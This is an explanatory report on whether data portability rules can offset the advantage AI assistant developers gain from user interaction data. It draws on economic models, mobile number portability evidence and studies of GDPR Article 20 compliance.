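# Data portability law and the advantage AI companies gain from user interaction data

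## How interaction data could entrench an AI leader, and what portability can move

Data portability is a user's ability to obtain their own data in reusable form, or to have the company that holds it send it to another provider. Legislators have adopted it partly to give people control over their data and partly to help competition, since people who can take their data with them should find it easier to switch providers. Regulators and courts have sometimes gone further and ordered a leading firm to give data to its rivals. Both ideas are now discussed for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers can use what people type, accept, reject and correct to improve their products.

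Someone who switches assistants after two years may be able to transfer their chat history, and perhaps the facts the first assistant had stored about their job and how they like things written. The improvements that the first developer made by studying millions of other people remain with that developer. The new assistant may therefore have detailed information about this user and still be the worse product.

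Interaction data records what users ask or do in a service and how they respond to what it returns. Some of it is explicit, such as a rating, but much more is implicit, such as when a user copies an answer or gives up and rephrases the question. In *The role of data for digital markets contestability*, a study of online search, retail and media for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Krämer, Schnurr and Broughton Micova (2020) point out that a retailer with active customers collects implicit data continuously and at low cost, as a by-product of running the shop. A newcomer can't collect this data until it has customers.

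### The feedback loop and where it can break

The worry about concentration rests on the data feedback loop. People produce data when they use a product, the developer uses that data to improve the product, and the better product draws more people, who produce more data. A firm that gets ahead in this loop may stay ahead.

Each link can fail. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, counts search, digital maps and music streaming among the few products with naturally strong loops, because using them clearly shows what people wanted and the firm can automate the learning. With other products, use is hard to track or is weak evidence of whether the customer was satisfied, so the firm has to ask for feedback or pay people to interpret it. Chatbot developers have added thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side answers for this reason, though how much they gain from them is an empirical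 question.

Even a working loop entrenches a leader only if more data keeps improving quality at the scale the competing firms have reached. Economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue that the gains from more data often run out early. They note in *Data-enabled learning* (2021) that in speech recognition, better algorithms and public datasets have removed most of the value of a firm's own customer recordings. Whether more data helps can also vary within a single product. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) found that a small search engine needed only about a fifth of its data to do its best on popular queries, while its results on rare queries were still improving when it used all of its data.

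Interaction data can entrench a leader only if better quality also attracts users. People choose an assistant on price, out of habit, or because their employer pays for it, and where these reasons dominate, few will switch over a modest difference in quality. The leader may still be secure, but for reasons that a law about data would not affect.

Finally, rivals must lack substitutes for the leader's data, and opinion is divided on whether they do. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that developers of generative AI can get training data openly or buy it, and that startups with better algorithms can outcompete firms rich in user data. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power comes less from stored datasets than from control over how future data are generated and who can access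 them. The two positions partly concern different kinds of data. A developer can license books, code or news archives from many sellers, but the company that runs an assistant collects the records of how people reacted to its answers and has little reason to sell them to a competitor. The Mercatus argument is therefore stronger for the text used in initial training than for interaction data, unless a rival can get the same improvement another way, for example by paying experts to grade answers.

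### Learning across users and within one user

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, draw the standard distinction between across-user and within-user learning. Across-user learning improves a product for everyone by pooling data from many users, as when Google Maps predicts traffic for one driver from the movements of all the others. Within-user learning improves it for one user from that user's own history, as when a smart thermostat learns when a household likes the heating on. The user who changed assistants left the across-user learning behind and tried to carry the within-user learning. Within-user learning creates a switching cost, meaning the money, time or loss a customer bears when changing provider, and this cost grows with every month of use.

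In their model two firms compete on price for the same customers, period after period. Firm *i* offers a standalone value *s*, which owes nothing to customer data, plus a learning value *f*(*N*) that rises with its past sales *N* until it reaches a ceiling. The incumbent *I* may start with more past sales than the entrant *E*. The entrant wins the market when

s_E − s_I ≥ (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

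where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period relative to this one. The right-hand side compares two weighted averages: the learning value each firm would offer now and in all later periods if it kept winning.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the incumbent has reached its ceiling, with a learning value of 10. The entrant has learned nothing yet but would reach 10 after serving the market for one period. Its average is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it wins only if its standalone product is better by at least 1. If it could use the same experience better and reach 12, its average would be 10.8, and it would win with no standalone advantage. It would sell below cost at first and recover the money later. A firm with less data can therefore overtake one with more. In this basic version of the model, the firm that creates more total value always wins.

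That reassuring result depends on firms competing on price. If every product had to be free, customers in the across-user case would compare only what the two firms offer today, 10 against 0, and the entrant would need a standalone advantage of 10. Many people use AI assistants for free. An entrant can still spend money on them in other ways, such as generous usage limits, but it cannot easily pay them to use a worse assistant while it learns.

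An outcome can also be efficient in this sense no matter who gets the gains. As the leader pulls ahead, its rival stops offering bargains to win customers back, and the leader can charge for its whole advantage. Hagiu and Wright show that customers may end up worse off as the leader learns more.

With within-user learning alone, the condition for winning is the same, but customers do better. They know that staying will make it harder to leave, so the winning firm has to compensate them with lower prices now. This assumes that people look several years ahead when they pick a product, which is a strong assumption. Within-user learning can have a large effect on organisations. Hagiu gives the example of a company whose customised version of ChatGPT improves as its employees use it, and asks how easily such a company could move to Claude. When both kinds of learning operate together, people want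 to be on the product that others will choose, because that product will improve most and leaving will be hard later. If they all expect the incumbent to keep its users, it can go on winning even when the entrant would have served everyone better.

### When a small lead becomes the whole market

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much bleaker conclusion from a different set-up. Their two firms compete by investing in quality, and data make the investment cheaper. The leader's share of demand is

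share = (1 + quality gap) / 2

so that equal quality gives each firm half, and a gap of 1 gives the leader everything. To raise its quality by *x*, a firm pays γx²/2 + αx(1 − D), where D is its share in the previous period, γ measures how hard innovation is in general, and α measures how much user data matter. With α at 0.4, the first small step costs 0.04 per unit of quality for a firm with 90% of the market and 0.36 for a rival with 10%. The leader improves nine times more cheaply at the margin, simply because more people used its product last time.

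A lead in quality therefore raises demand, which lowers the cost of the next improvement. The two firms take turns to invest, so the gap can still narrow when the weaker one has its turn. But if the gap starts slightly larger, the extra amount grows by at least a fixed proportion each period until one firm has the whole market. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that over a long enough horizon the market tips for almost any starting difference in quality, meaning that one firm captures all demand in some period and stays dominant afterwards. Both firms then innovate more slowly. The loser gives up because it knows the leader could match any improvement at lower cost, which leaves the leader no reason to spend money defending its position. Even an entrant with better technology may stay out. Prüfer and Schottmüller also describe a domino effect, in which a firm uses data from one market to enter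 and tip another where the same data are useful.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The firms take turns to invest and do not compete on price. Only the previous period's demand counts as data, so older records are worthless. The weaker firm cannot buy data elsewhere, and quality has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a limit, a rival that kept some customers would catch up once the leader got close to that limit. In Hagiu and Wright's model, by contrast, more data eventually stops improving the product, and an entrant can use low prices to win its first customers. The disagreement is about things one can in principle measure, above all whether a rival's product still gets better with more data after the leader's has stopped improving.

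### What a tenfold lead is worth

A formula that many people use as a first approximation captures diminishing returns:

quality = a + b ln(data)

Here *a* covers everything unrelated to interaction data, such as computing power and engineers' skill, and *b* is the strength of learning. Each doubling of the data adds the same amount to quality, about 0.69*b*, so the millionth record adds far less than the hundredth. If two firms have the same *a* and one has ten times the data, the quality gap is *b* × ln(10), or about 2.3*b*. The gap depends only on the ratio, so a lead of ten million users over one million gives the same gap as a thousand over a hundred.

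The table converts the gap into market shares using Prüfer and Schottmüller's demand rule, after multiplying the gap by a number *r* for how strongly users respond to quality. It starts from a tenfold data lead. For later rounds it assumes, as they do, that only the latest round's data count, and that each firm gets data in proportion to its share. The values of *b* and *r* are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI assistants in this form.

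| Learning strength b | User response r | Leader's share, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 73% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

With weak learning, having ten times the data adds two percentage points to the leader's share. With learning ten times as strong, the same data lead adds 23 points if users respond fully and 6 if most of them hardly notice the difference. In the third row, the leader starts with 73% of the market, but its lead fades because that share brings in less than three times the rival's data, well short of the tenfold lead it started with. The loop reinforces itself only in the last row. A large market share at one moment is therefore poor evidence that data sustain it.

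The rival can also compete through *a*, the part of product quality unrelated to user data. To cancel the leader's whole data advantage, its *a* would have to be 0.46 higher than the leader's in the third row, but only 0.05 higher in the first. The logarithm is an imperfect model here because it never completely flattens. Where quality does reach a ceiling, as Klein and colleagues saw for popular searches, two firms that have both reached it have no data advantage over each other, whatever the ratio between their data stocks.

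### Export, continuous access and bulk sharing

Laws governing data transfer use three different tools, and much confusion in the policy debate comes from expecting one to achieve what another is designed to do.

A one-off export gives the user a copy of their data, which they can keep or upload elsewhere. This makes switching easier because the new provider can recover some of the within-user learning the person would otherwise lose. But the copy starts going out of date immediately, and requesting and moving it takes effort.

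Continuous access is a form of portability in which a recipient the user chooses keeps receiving that user's data through a technical interface, with the user's permission. It lowers switching costs further and lets people use two services side by side without starting from nothing in either. Krämer and colleagues call such data deep because it contains a lot of information about each person. They contrast it with broad data, which covers many people and so better represents the whole user base.

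Bulk data sharing requires a firm to give rivals data about many users at once, usually anonymised, without each user having to ask. It is the tool aimed at the data gap, but it does little for an individual who wants to switch, because a rival cannot pick that person's history out of an anonymised file. CERRE recommends combining it with continuous access so that rivals can obtain data that are both representative and detailed.

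Prüfer argues in *Competition Policy and Data Sharing on Data-driven Markets* that portability could not also close the data gap, even if many people used it, for several reasons. The leader keeps its own copy of everything a user takes away. The right to portability in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover what a firm has inferred by combining the records of millions of people. And a single person who moves their data will see no improvement in the new service as a result, so most people have no motive to do it.

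Suppose the leader holds the records of 10 million users and its rival those of 1 million, all equally useful. By the formula above, one more user's history raises the rival's quality by about *b* divided by a million. If half a million of the leader's users sent copies, which would be a remarkably high response, the rival would have the records of 1.5 million and the quality gap would shrink from 2.3*b* to 1.9*b*. Prüfer's last reason is weaker for AI assistants than for search. Someone who moves a long chat history may notice the benefit straight away, because the new assistant can draw on it in its next answer. This gain from within-user learning could persuade people to switch, even though moving a history does almost nothing for the pooled data. If they do switch, the rival also gets the data they produce from then on, which over time may matter more than the archive they brought.

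Portability can even help the incumbent. *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?* (Lam and Liu, 2019) models consumers who decide how much data to give an incumbent before an entrant arrives. Easier switching later makes it less risky to hand over data now, so people hand over more. The entrant can receive the data users provided, but only the incumbent keeps what it derived from those data. When the service built on what it derived is valuable enough, the extra data strengthen the incumbent more than easier switching weakens it, and entry becomes harder. This result depends on people adjusting their behaviour to a legal right many may never have heard of, so it is better treated as a possibility to look for than as a forecast.

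In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, bulk sharing removes the tipping mechanism because both firms then face the same innovation costs. Its effect on total welfare is still ambiguous, since two active firms pay twice for overlapping research, and their simulations favour sharing mainly where data matter a great deal. Hagiu and Wright argue that an entrant expecting to receive the leader's data has less reason to compete for customers in the meantime, so the leader can charge more. Consumers lose on balance only if the entrant's product is strong enough that it would otherwise have cut prices sharply, but not so strong that it would win before receiving any data. Outside that range, sharing either helps consumers or makes no difference to them.

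### How to tell whether a rule worked

Theory supports several different predictions, so the record of actual portability and sharing rules matters, and this section follows six outcomes in each case. One is uptake, the share of eligible people or firms that use a right or service. A right that very few use can hardly have changed a market through the data it moved, although the risk that users will leave may discipline a firm a little even when few do.

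The next thing to check is switching, which differs from uptake because people may connect their data to a second service and still keep the first. Prices, or quality where the service is free, show whether firms respond when customers can switch more easily. Entry means new firms offering the service, but many firms can enter and all stay small.

Market shares most directly measure market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Shares can stay the same even when many customers switch. If a leader with 80% of customers loses one in twenty of them to a rival with 20%, and the rival loses one in five of its customers to the leader, each firm gains and loses four percentage points. Their shares don't change, though 8% of all customers have switched. Profits help distinguish concentration from market power, a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below,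 the competitive level without losing its customers. A leader may keep its share but earn less because it had to cut prices to keep customers.

A rule can be worthwhile by one of these measures and not by another. Jeon and Menicucci (2023), in *Data Portability and Competition*, analyze consumers' gains and firms' profits separately, and find that fiercer competition at one stage is only one side of a trade-off for consumers. A rule that gives people better prices but leaves the same firm in the lead has helped them without reducing concentration.

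## Keeping a phone number when changing operator

Telephone regulators required a simple form of portability before legislators applied the idea to personal data. Number portability requires operators to let customers keep their number when they leave. Singapore was the first country to introduce it for mobile phones, in 1997. The UK and Hong Kong followed in 1999 and the United States in 2003. Because countries adopted the rule at different times, economists can compare those that already had it with those that did not yet.

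### How a number moves between networks

Without portability, customers who changed operator had to take a new number. They had to tell everyone about the change and print new business cards, and they missed calls from people who had only the old number (Buehler and Haucap, 2004, *Mobile Number Portability*). Businesses had more to lose. American companies, for example, print their toll-free 800 numbers on catalogues and advertisements, and until 1993 they could not take these numbers to another carrier. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, explains that local telephone companies used the three digits after 800 to identify the long-distance carrier that should receive the call. On May 1, 1993, a new switching system allowed them to route any 800 number to any carrier.

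Mobile operators can route calls to a transferred number in two ways. With call forwarding, the call goes first to the old network, which passes it on to the new one. With a database lookup, the operator finds the number's current network and sends the call straight there. The lookup costs more to set up but less per call.

The procedure can be short for the customer. *Competition Impact Assessment of the Mobile Number Portability Act (RA No. 11202)* (Olivo, Flores and Bañez, 2025) describes how it works in the Philippines. A subscriber asks the current operator for a nine-digit code, and the operator checks with a central clearing house that the subscriber owes it no money and has not moved the number in the past 60 days. The subscriber then has 15 days to take the code to the new operator, which forwards the application to the clearing house and activates the number, sometimes on a new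 SIM card. The process is free and must take no more than 48 hours, not counting the time for the subscriber's own steps. In the United States, the process usually took two or three hours.

Portability removes only part of the cost of switching. Kim (2005) estimated that it reduced average switching costs in South Korea by more than 35% (reviewed in Lyons, *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*). Customers who leave a contract early may still have to pay a fee, which averaged about $170 in American mobile plans both before and after portability.

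### Why prices could go either way

In economic theory, prices do not necessarily fall when customers can leave more easily. Switching costs let an operator charge locked-in customers more, but they also give it a reason to offer discounts to new customers, who become profitable once they are locked in. Number portability lowers switching costs, which weakens both the motive to raise prices and the motive to offer discounts.

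Suppose an operator charges existing customers €10 a month more than it could if they were free to leave, and gives new customers €30 a month off. Portability ends both the extra charge and the discount. The average price then falls by €6 if nine in ten customers are existing ones, but rises by €10 if half are new. Portability is therefore most likely to raise the average price in a fast-growing market, where many customers are new.

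Some operators have to charge old and new customers the same, so a single price must both earn money from existing customers and attract new ones. According to Viard, portability affects that price in both directions. It pushes the price down because an operator's own customers become more willing to leave, and because customers respond more to price cuts when they worry less that an operator charging little today to grow will exploit them later. It pushes the price up because new customers become less valuable to capture and a rival's customers can be attracted with a smaller discount.

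In Buehler and Haucap's model, number portability can lower the incumbent's subscription fee and raise the entrant's. Without portability, a customer who joins the entrant has to give up a number worth *S*. The incumbent can therefore charge *S*/3 more than it would without switching costs, while the entrant has to charge *S*/3 less. If *S* is €9, each adjustment is €3. Portability removes both adjustments, so the entrant's customers pay more than before, although those who switched to it no longer lose a number. The average fee still falls because the incumbent has more customers. In this version of the model, the incumbent also loses market share and profit.

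### What happened to prices

Viard's is the most convincing single study. American rules required carriers to offer similar customers, old or new, the same terms, and toll-free minutes were growing quickly, so portability could in theory have raised prices. Viard collected 219 contracts for large business customers, some with toll-free calling and some without, that AT&T filed with the regulator between 1990 and 1994. Customers could already switch carriers for ordinary long-distance calls without losing a number, so the contracts without toll-free calling served as a comparison group.

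Average call prices across these contracts were 4.4% lower after portability, after allowing for AT&T's costs and the type of contract. Viard found that prices fell by 7.8% on contracts with toll-free service and did not change significantly on those without it. Nearly half of the 7.8% fall came between the regulator's decision in August 1991 and the start of portability in May 1993, as AT&T was already losing some of its power over customers who knew they would soon be able to switch and keep their numbers.

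Toll-free calls made up about 31% of the average contract, so a 4.4% fall in the total contract price implies a fall of about 14% in the toll-free part (4.4 divided by 0.31). This is close to what Viard found in the separate toll-free rates of AT&T and its rival MCI. Prices fell more on larger contracts, which fits the idea that companies with well-known numbers had been the most locked in. The regulator also let customers cancel these AT&T contracts when portability began, so an unexpired contract did not stop a company from moving its number.

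Evidence from American mobile phones supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *The economic impact of wireless number portability* (Park, 2011) found that monthly prices fell by $0.19 (0.97%) on plans with the fewest minutes, $3.64 (4.84%) on medium plans and $10.29 (6.81%) on high-volume plans. Heavy users gained most, as they had with toll-free numbers.

Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, used similar data on the plans that carriers advertised in 26 metropolitan areas from January 2003 to June 2004. They estimated that prices fell by an average of 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. The estimate shrank to 2.1% when they dropped the first two months and the last one. Every major American market got portability on the same day in November 2003, so they had no market without it for comparison, and anything else that changed mobile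 prices that winter could explain part of the estimated fall.

European countries introduced the rule at different times. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2013) covers 47 operators in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006. Most of these countries adopted portability because the European Commission required it, so they were less likely to be responding to their own price trends. Cho and colleagues estimate that prices fell by at least 4.15% and that consumers gained at least €2.15 per person per quarter, or about €880 million per quarter across the 15 countries.

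Chile's 2012 reform went further by freeing customers from contract restrictions when they switched. *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry* uses data from individual customers' bills and estimates that the average price fell by 7.2%. Discounts for new customers shrank at the same time, as the theory predicts when operators can no longer count on keeping the people they attract. People who seldom switched probably gained more than those who had been moving between introductory offers.

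Regulators who assessed portability in advance mostly counted what switchers would save by keeping their numbers, rather than these price effects. In a 1998 assessment for Hong Kong that Lyons cites, those savings came to between $39 and $71 per subscriber over ten years, while the benefit from stronger competition came to $1.

### The effect of porting speed

Lyons found that portability lowered prices only where numbers could be moved quickly. Lyons used data from 30 countries between 1999 and 2006 and measured price as operators' revenue per minute of calls. Among countries with portability, the maximum time the rules allowed for moving a number ranged from two hours in Ireland and Australia to 30 days in France.

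Where the limit on porting time was five days or less, prices fell by between 7.7% and 9.0% in the short run. The effect grows over time because each quarter's price depends partly on the previous quarter's. In Lyons's preferred version, about 38% of a price change carries over into the next quarter, so an initial fall of 7.7% eventually becomes 7.7 / (1 − 0.38), or about 12.4%. The highest long-run estimate is 14.5%. Lyons found no significant effect in countries with slower porting.

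Lyons chose the five-day cutoff because it left enough countries on each side for a comparison, so it is not a proven threshold. Countries that insisted on fast porting may also have regulated mobile operators more strictly in other ways, and Lyons had no data on those rules or on the fees that some operators charged for porting. But the explanation is plausible, and UK data support it. Moving a number there originally took 25 days on average, and in the first two years only 12% of residential customers who switched operator kept their number. Once the average fell to five days, about 18% did. Among businesses, the share rose from half to about 80%.

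Even when switching is fast, people won't use a right they have never heard of. In the Philippines, with its 48-hour limit, subscribers moved only 0.05% of registered numbers in the first three years. In a survey by Olivo and colleagues, 80% of respondents were unfamiliar with the law, and 31% of those said they would probably have switched had they known. The operators had paid for a system that could move 10 million numbers a year, but they used less than 1% of that capacity. DITO, which had entered the market in 2021 against two established operators, won customers from both during the first ten months, but the inflow then began to decline. Smart, one of those two, gained more customers than it lost over the whole period to the end of 2024. Olivo and colleagues still conclude that portability made the operators compete harder, but they base this on switching figures and don't estimate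 its effect on prices.

### Lower prices without weaker leaders

Number portability can lower prices without weakening the market leader, and can even strengthen it. Chen and colleagues found that American customers moved towards better networks. Verizon had the highest satisfaction ratings and AT&T had the lowest. They cut prices by almost the same amount, 5.6% and 5.7%, but Verizon's average share across 25 cities rose from 31.2% to 32.5%, while AT&T's fell from 19.5% to 15.2%. Verizon was already the largest operator in most of those cities. Customers who had put up with poor reception to keep their number were better off, but portability did not make the market less concentrated.

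In Hong Kong, operators charged less for calls within their own network, which favoured the large networks. *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) found that portability pushed prices down but could speed up concentration because of this pricing. If calls within a network cost 5 cents a minute, calls to the other network cost 10 cents, and people call subscribers at random, the average minute costs 6.5 cents on a network with 70% of subscribers and 8.5 cents on its rival with 30%. Having to give up their phone number had been one of the few things keeping customers on the smaller network, and portability removed it.

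Wei and Zhu's *Pro-Competition Public Policy in Network Markets with Switching Costs* (2010) examined 218 operators in 52 countries from 2003 to 2009. It found that small operators gained market share after number portability was introduced, especially in fast-growing and less concentrated markets, but large operators made greater profits. A later version, *The Asymmetric Impact of Customer Information Portability on Service Competition* (2018), attributes this to large operators keeping the more valuable customers, who were on contracts, while small ones attracted pay-as-you-go users, who spent less.

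The invented figures below show how this can happen in a growing market where serving a customer costs €20 a month.

| | Before portability | After portability |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's customers (share) | 70 (70%) | 78 (65%) |
| Leader's price | €30.00 | €29.50 |
| Leader's monthly profit | €700 | €741 |
| Rival's customers (share) | 30 (30%) | 42 (35%) |
| Rival's price | €28.00 | €24.00 |
| Rival's monthly profit | €240 | €168 |
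| Average price | €29.40 | €27.58 |

The average price and market concentration both fall, but the leader's profit grows and its rival's shrinks. Someone who looked only at market shares would think the rival was catching up.

This outcome requires the leader to cut its price by less than the rival, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Steady State Approach to a Network Externality Market With Switching Costs* (Keller, Miller and Wei, 2010) reports that leaders did cut less. It argues that a general price cut costs a large operator a lot of revenue because many of its customers are contented and would stay anyway, while an upstart has few such customers and can afford to undercut. The paper describes itself as preliminary and incomplete, and its main regressions use 199 observations. The link between an operator's size and its prices also changes direction when the paper measures size relative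 to the national population instead of by market share.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite in the United States. By their estimate, a carrier with 35% of a city's market cut its prices by about 8%, while one with 10% raised them by about 1%, much as Buehler and Haucap's model predicts for an incumbent and an entrant. This pattern is also fragile, because it emerged only after they adjusted for the way prices and market shares influence each other. To make that adjustment, they used the territories that regional telephone companies had inherited from the break-up of AT&T in 1984.

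### When operators earn more

*Out of the Trap* (Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria, 2022) is the most serious challenge to the view that portability hurts operators. It compares 563 operators in 178 countries between 2000 and 2017, of which 337 became subject to portability. After the change, average revenue per user rose by 16% and operating profit by about $47 million a quarter. The results were similar without the countries that never adopted the rule.

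They explain this with the discounts that operators use to win customers. Many people start with a cheap prepaid service and later upgrade to a contract. If switching is hard, whoever sells the prepaid service will probably sell the upgrade too, so operators compete fiercely for beginners. In their model two operators each sell a basic service and then an upgrade. The cost of using a less suitable brand is T_b for the basic service and T_a for the upgrade, so a higher number means that the two brands are less interchangeable. The upgrade costs *c* more to supply than the basic service. The total a customer pays for both is

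with high switching costs: 1.5 T_b + 0.5 T_a + c

with none: T_b + T_a + c

Suppose T_b is 6, T_a is 10, *c* is 5, and customers value the upgrade at 15 more than the basic service. With high switching costs, each operator charges 3 for the basic service and 16 for the upgrade, a total of 19. When switching is free, the prices are 6 and 15, a total of 21. The upgrade gets cheaper, but the basic service doubles in price because winning a beginner no longer guarantees the later sale. If the brands were equally distinct in both services, the total would not change.

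The data fit this account fairly well. Revenue per prepaid user rose by about 16%, revenue per contract user barely changed, and more people took contracts. But revenue per user is a poor measure of price, because someone who talks for twice as long at a rate 10% lower pays 80% more. Lyons measured revenue per minute and found that it fell where porting was quick, so both results could be true if people used their phones more. The profit figures are harder to dismiss, and they are a good reason not to assume that operators lose whatever customers gain.

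Operators can also replace one barrier to switching with another. *An Examination of Numerical Portability in Mobile Communication in Uruguay* (Gandelman, Roldán and Viera, 2025) found that Uruguayan operators moved more of their customers onto contracts after number portability began. The market became more concentrated measured by subscribers but less so by data traffic, and mobile data became cheaper.

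In March 2025, South Korea's competition authority fined the three main operators a combined 114 billion won (about $78 million), alleging that they had coordinated their sales incentives from 2015 to 2022 so that none of them would gain too many customers through portability, as MLex reported in *South Korean telecom giants fined by KFTC for customer-switching collusion* (2025). The operators deny colluding and say they were complying with the telecoms regulator, according to Asia Business Daily. If the authority is right, the operators held back switching for almost seven years, even though customers could keep their numbers.

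### Callers who no longer know the network

Portability can also harm people who never switch. In many countries the first digits of a mobile number used to show which network it belonged to, and calls to some networks cost more than others. Once people can keep their numbers when they switch, those digits no longer reliably tell callers which network they are calling. Buehler and Haucap examine how this affects termination charges, the fees a mobile operator collects for connecting calls from fixed lines to its customers.

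Suppose people would make 10 minutes of calls if calls were free, and one minute less for each cent charged per minute. Connecting a minute costs the mobile operator 2 cents. If callers know each network's price, an operator earns most by charging 6 cents. If they know only the average of two networks' prices, each operator charges about 7.3 cents. An operator that raises its price keeps all the extra revenue per minute, but the average rises by only half as much, so it loses fewer calls than if callers knew its price, and its rival loses calls too. Both operators therefore charge more than a monopolist would and earn less from these calls than before. In the model, operators use this income to keep subscription fees low, so mobile customers also lose part of the benefit of portability.

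Whether mobile customers gain overall then depends on how much they valued keeping their numbers and how many calls come from fixed lines. Regulators can avoid the problem by capping termination charges. They can also help callers identify the network, as Germany did with a free enquiry line and Portugal with a tone before the call connects. Finland also tried a tone, but callers found it so annoying that the country dropped it. The United States never had separate prefixes for mobile networks, so callers there could not identify the network from the number even before portability.

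### Why a phone number is an easy thing to move

Portability had a good chance of working here because the number was all that customers needed to take with them. They were reluctant to leave because other people knew their number, and a number is equally useful on any network. The new operator does not have to interpret or convert it, and the old one cannot hand over an incomplete or outdated version. Calls arrive as soon as the transfer is complete, so it is easy to check whether the transfer has worked, which helps a regulator set and enforce a deadline.

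A customer can also get the full benefit of switching immediately, without persuading friends or colleagues to switch too. Where calls within a network are cheaper, as in Hong Kong, someone who joins a smaller operator does lose something, but this is because of the operators' prices, which a regulator can address separately. The old operator keeps nothing of value from having held the number, whereas an AI developer keeps what it has learned from pooling many users' data.

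## The GDPR right to take personal data elsewhere

Since 25 May 2018, Article 20 of the GDPR has let people in the EU obtain the personal data that a social network, shop or bank holds about them and pass it to another company. It was the first general right of this kind, and California, Brazil and China have since adopted their own versions. Unlike a transferred phone number, a list of the films someone has watched is useful to a second streaming service only if that service can read the file and has built something that uses it.

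### What Article 20 covers

Only individuals can use Article 20, and only for data that concern them, that they "provided" to the company, and that the company processes by automated means. The company's legal basis for using the data must also be the person's consent or a contract with them. Data processed on another basis the GDPR allows, such as the company's "legitimate interests", fall outside the right. For example, a shop that keeps a customer's address to deliver orders under a contract would have to hand it over, but might not have to hand over records it keeps to detect fraud. The right does not cover official tasks carried out in the public interest. It also must not harm the rights of other people, which can matter when a message thread or photo album includes them.

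Companies must supply the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (Wong and Henderson, 2019) describes a retailer's file with labelled columns for product, cost and date. The file meets the requirement because software can pick out each item, which it could not do reliably with a screenshot of the same table. The UK's data protection regulator suggests CSV, XML or JSON, three text formats that most software can read. A company normally has one month to respond, or three if the requests are complex or numerous, and it usually cannot charge.

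Companies still have some choice in how they provide the data. In 2021 an Amsterdam court held that the "machine-readable" requirement did not oblige a company to provide a CSV file or a live technical interface (Reimsbach-Kounatze and Molnar, 2024, *The impact of data portability on user empowerment, innovation, and competition*, a note for the OECD).

Under Article 20, people can obtain their personal data themselves or have the company send it directly to another company, but the second option applies only "where technically feasible". Regulators want companies' systems to be compatible but do not require it. If two companies have never connected their systems, the user has to download the data from one and upload it to the other. Article 20 does not oblige the second company to accept it.

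### Supplied, observed and inferred data

The scope of the right depends largely on the word "provided". Someone who uses a music service supplies some data deliberately, such as a playlist. The service observes other data, such as which songs they skip, and may infer from both that they like jazz. The EU's national regulators interpreted "provided" broadly in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016, revised 2017). Wong and Henderson explain that this interpretation covers what people knowingly supply and what a company gathers as they use its service, but not what it derives by analysing those data.

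*The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives activity logs and search history as examples of observed data and a credit score as an example of inferred data. The firm calls the inclusion of observed data one of the most controversial parts of the guidance. The guidance does not bind courts, and some legal scholars think the GDPR's wording also supports a narrower right that covers only the data people supply.

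The dispute matters because implicit interaction data, such as clicks and skipped songs, are observed data. On the narrow reading, people could take their playlists but not the listening record that a new service would use to learn their taste. Similarly, a question typed into an AI assistant is supplied data, a log of which answers the user copied is observed data, and a guess about the user's profession is inferred data. Even on the broad reading, the incumbent keeps its inferences, which are what strengthen it in Lam and Liu's model.

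### What researchers received when they asked

On the day the GDPR took effect, Wong and Henderson began asking 230 organisations for the data they held about one of the two researchers. By late August, 172 (74.8%) had completed the request. Of these, 32 said they held only an email address and correspondence, so about 140 of the 230 (61%) sent data. The median response took 19 days. One bank sent scans of printed tables, and another organisation sent other people's personal data by mistake. Four organisations said it was the first such request they had received.

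Some of this could be expected of a law only weeks old, but the results were little better two years later. Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues (2021), in *Data Portability between Online Services*, sent requests to 182 services, including many of the most visited websites in Germany. Companies had become quicker, taking a median of four days, but only 135 (74%) sent an export within the legal time limit. Only 52 services (29%) complied fully by sending an export on time, in an acceptable format, and with all the data the testers had supplied. About one in seven of the services that sent data had mistaken the request for one under the GDPR's separate right of access, which lets people see their data but does not set the same format rules.

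The researchers then repeated the exercise to see whether companies were merely slow to adapt. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024) followed 129 services from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 31% complied fully in the first year, 29% in the second and 33% in the third. Only 20 services, or 16%, did so in all three years.

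| Share of 129 services that | in no year | in one year | in two years | in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sent an export | 6% | 12% | 25% | 57% |
| sent it on time in an acceptable format | 44% | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| also included all the supplied data | 53% | 17% | 15% | 16% |

Most services could produce a file, but many could not produce one that another company's software could reliably read. Services also tended to get the same result each year: 16% passed all three times and 53% failed all three times. If each year's results had been random, about 3% would have passed all three times (0.31 × 0.29 × 0.33) and about 33% would have failed all three times. The outcome therefore depended mostly on which company the user was leaving. Among social networks and messaging services, 26% passed every year, compared with 4% of entertainment services.

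The sample does not represent all companies. The testers combined Germany's hundred most popular sites with services they already used, over a third of the companies were German, and about half the accounts were new ones filled with invented activity. Compliance among all companies is probably lower than in the sample, because popular services complied somewhat more often than others.

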